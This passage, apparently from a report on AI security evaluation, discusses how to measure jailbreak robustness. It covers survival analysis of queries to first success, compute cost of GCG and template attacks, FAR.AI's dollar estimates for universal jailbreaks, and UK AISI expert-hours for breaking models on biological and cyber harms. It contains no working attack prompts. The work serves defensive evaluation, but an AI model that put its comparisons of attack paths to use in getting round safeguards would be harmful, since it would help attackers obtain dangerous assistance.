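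The results also depend on which attacks are replayed. Most of the 2,679 replayed attacks came from the less robust models, and only 44 came from Opus 4.5. Since attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones, this makes the strong models look more robust than they are. Gray Swan's later selection of attacks that work on several models reduces this problem, but it can miss a weakness that only one model has.

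Publishing attack results exposes a developer to bad press. VentureBeat's survey of developers ran under a headline about attackers hijacking Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time. Anthropic had published that figure itself, and it applied only without safeguards. Google had published no comparable figure, so it could not get a similar headline, but the lack of a figure is not evidence that a model is robust.

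Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition regularly, with new scenarios and current models each time. This would keep the attacks up to date and give each developer less control over the choice of test. The organizers would need to include a few older models in every round so that readers could tell whether a lower success rate came from a safer model or an easier test.

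## Is the effort needed to break a system a better measure?

When worst-case success rates reach 100% for every defense, testers can still compare how much effort the easiest successful attack path takes against each one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take this idea from classical computer security, which rates a system by its work factor, the computing effort an attacker needs to break it. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If testers allow ten attempts, attacks on both models have a 100% success rate, although the second took ten times as much effort.

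### Queries to first success

The simplest measure of effort is the median number of queries to first success, which is the number of attempts per goal an attacker needs to achieve half of the goals. Testers stop after a limited number of attempts, so some goals usually remain unachieved. For those goals, they know only that an attacker needs more attempts than they made. Statisticians call such observations right-censored (*Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, 2017).

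Dropping the unbroken goals can reverse a comparison. Suppose testers make up to 100 attempts at each of ten goals on two invented systems:

| System | Attempts on which goals first broke | Never broken | Median without unbroken goals | Correct median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70, 80, 90 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 3, 8, 20 | 7 | 8 | over 100 |

Without its seven unbroken goals, B looks more than four times as easy to break as A, although it is much harder.

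If every goal gets the same number of attempts, the median is the N at which ASR@N reaches 50%. In the original Best-of-N experiment, this took just over 100 attempts on GPT-4o and about 10,000 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. That is a roughly 100-fold difference, although the models' final success rates differed by less than a factor of two.

Testers may also have to abandon some goals early, for example when money runs out. The Kaplan–Meier estimator handles this case. *Too much information* (2022) uses it for logic-solving programs that researchers sometimes stopped before they finished. For each attempt number t on which at least one goal breaks, let n be the number of goals still unbroken and under test just before it, and d the number that break. Then

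share of goals unbroken after N attempts = Π (1 − d/n),

where the product runs over every such t up to N. Suppose one of ten goals breaks on attempt 10, which leaves 90% unbroken. After attempt 50, the testers abandon four goals and continue with the other five. If one of these breaks on attempt 80, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 4/5 = 72%. Counting the abandoned goals as unbroken would give 80%, and leaving them out entirely would give 67%. The method assumes that testers' reasons for stopping have nothing to do with how hard a goal is. If they give up on the goals that look hopeless, the system will seem easier to break than it is.

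*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to agents. The researchers' attack program tries up to ten plans for each harmful task, so they count plans instead of queries. To get a figure even when fewer than half of the tasks break, they add up the share of tasks broken after one plan, after two, and so on. If the shares after one, two and three plans are 20%, 50% and 60%, the total is 1.3. If 60% of tasks break on the first plan and no others break later, the total is 1.8. The second total is higher because the system breaks sooner, although the final attack success rate is the same.

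*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per goal by the success rate to get the effort per success, including effort wasted on goals the attacker never achieved. In the invented example, this is 40 attempts for A and 244 for B. If the attacker gives up on each goal after 20 attempts, the figures become 39 and 57, so B's advantage shrinks from sixfold to less than 1.5-fold without any change in either system. Giving up early can save effort only for an attacker who would be satisfied with any of the ten goals.

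### The cost in computing

Queries are a poor unit for comparing attacks because one step of GCG, which searches for text to add to a request, runs the target model more than 100 times. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations in each attack. Processing text takes about 2 × (model parameters) × (tokens) operations. They run the attack with different step limits, up to ten, and calculate the share of goals achieved and the average computing used per goal at each limit. Plotting these two figures shows the risk at any computing budget. They summarize the curve by the computing needed to reach a 50% success rate.

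The table shows this figure, in trillions of operations, for two sizes of Qwen2.5. The template attack picks at random from a list of known disguises.

| Attack | 0.5B model | 7B model | Increase in cost | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20-fold | 99% → 73% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8-fold | 99% → 94% |

An attacker who can choose will use the templates, which need less compute, so the larger model takes 2.8 times as much compute to break, not 20 times. Much of the 20-fold increase for GCG also has little to do with resistance. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes many times more compute even if the attack needs no extra steps. In the template attack, most of the compute goes to the judge, whose size stayed the same.

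Extra safety training had a similarly small effect on the attack path that needed the least computation. It raised the computation needed for the template attack on Qwen3-4B from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations, a 16% increase. It also made the model more vulnerable to GCG, which had not reached 50% before the training but did afterwards, with 189 trillion operations.

When an attack never reaches a 50% success rate, Ehghaghi and colleagues record its cost as infinite, but the model isn't necessarily safe. PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests, has an infinite cost on one version of Tulu 3 even though it achieved 42% of the goals. Recording the cost as greater than the amount spent would be more accurate.

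Attackers can also run the compute-heavy search on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues built GCG attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent them to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed commercial system. (The paper's description of its models instead lists a version of Tulu 3 as the source.) Success leveled off at 15% of the goals, so more computing on the small model helped little. The paper reports no direct GCG attack on Qwen3-8B, so we don't know how much less computing the attacker needed this way. All of these models are small, and the researchers did not test attacks adapted to a particular defense.

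### A price in dollars

The *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs it, tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model and divided its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It found 63 for Grok 4.5, at $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it treated those results as right-censored and used the rule of three to calculate a lower limit of $14,200.

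FAR.AI's formula gives the average amount an attacker would have to spend, but FAR.AI presents the result, $14,200, as the minimum. If the average is exactly $14,200 and every combination has the same small chance of working, one attacker in ten will succeed after spending about $1,500 or less.

The price also depends on how it is calculated. For cyberattacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses simple division to get $24 for Grok 4.5. The formula behind the $14,200 limit, which adds the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, gives $206. That formula assumes the attacker tests each combination on a few requests before paying for a full test. Without this step, the cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same area rises from $581 to $6,200. The models' ranking stays the same under all the settings FAR.AI tried, so it is more trustworthy than any of the prices.

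Skill makes an even larger difference. When experts chose the combinations, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's prices cover model usage fees but not the experts' wages or the work of building the attack software. FAR.AI warns that these are not market prices.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its own experts need to break a system. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from the earlier model and more than seven hours to get it from the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Both attacks achieved similar rates of compliance,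 so comparing success rates would not have shown the improvement.

The 40-fold figure comes from one evaluation of each model, and a single search can be lucky or unlucky. If an expert's chance of success in the next minute is the same however long the search has taken, one observation per model gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the ratio of average search times. Five independent searches of each model with the same average times would narrow it to about 11 to 160. Real searches are probably more predictable than this, because experts work through a plan. The experts' tasks also clearly differed, since a publicly known attack was enough for the earlier model and the later one required a new attack. However, the ten minutes exclude the time someone else had already spent inventing the known attack.

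The effort also depends on the kind of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's red team, says one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the stronger results to companies' investment in particular safeguards, not to more capable models, and calls time "a pretty rough metric".

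In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the AISI team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security company Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

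The drop from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026 doesn't show that defenses got weaker, since the tests covered different harms and models. The GPT-5.6 results show how much a cost estimate depends on the search method. FAR.AI's search found no working attack on GPT-5.6 Sol and produced the $14,200 limit, while AISI's experts had broken versions of GPT-5.6 within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that AISI reported before release, which may explain part of the difference. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work would cost $1,200, so $14,200 can't serve as a lower limit for all attackers.

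### Finding an attack and using it again

An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If an expert finds one in seven hours and 1,000 people then use it, that is about 25 seconds of expert time per user. A best-of-N attack requires a new search for each goal, so a universal jailbreak can take less total effort for someone with many goals, even if finding it takes much longer than a single best-of-N search.

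Testers should therefore report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that took experts weeks to find could still get a serious rating if anyone can copy it.

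How long a jailbreak stays useful matters too. A company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak after discovering it, which forces attackers to find another. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't update their copies, and UK AISI notes that basic techniques can cheaply undo the model's training to refuse.

Automation reduces the effort needed to find attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star also describes the red team using a program to send a chatbot thousands of questions. As such tools improve, an expert can make more attempts in an hour, so hours measured in different years are not equivalent. To tell whether a new model is harder to break, testers would have to attack an older one again with the tools used on the new one.

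### Does a higher cost stop attackers?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should make attacks require too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. Requiring more effort does exclude some people. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its expert took to develop a similar attack, and many novices would presumably give up.

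A longer search also gives the provider more chances to notice it. If each failed attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of alerting the provider, an attacker who fails 100 times has about a 10% chance of being detected. With 40 times as many failures, the chance is about 98%. This helps only if the attacker searches on the provider's service. Someone who develops the attack on an open model, or copies a finished attack, may produce hardly any failed attempts. The provider then has to detect successful misuse, which is harder because the attack has already got past the safeguards.

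Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the safety of the leading models together depends heavily on the least protected ones that attackers can reach. If Grok 4.5 can give the same help as Claude Fable 5, an attacker has little reason to spend $14,200 breaking Fable. Strong safeguards therefore deter attackers most when the model they protect can do something that less protected models can't. Neither $14,200 nor seven hours of expert work would stop a government or a large criminal group.

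UK AISI makes the more limited claim that safeguards delay easy misuse of a new capability and give society time to prepare. It calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Its December 2025 report cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Once an open model has the same capability, an attacker can use that model instead of breaking the closed model's safeguards, so with a gap of that size the buffer would last less than a year.
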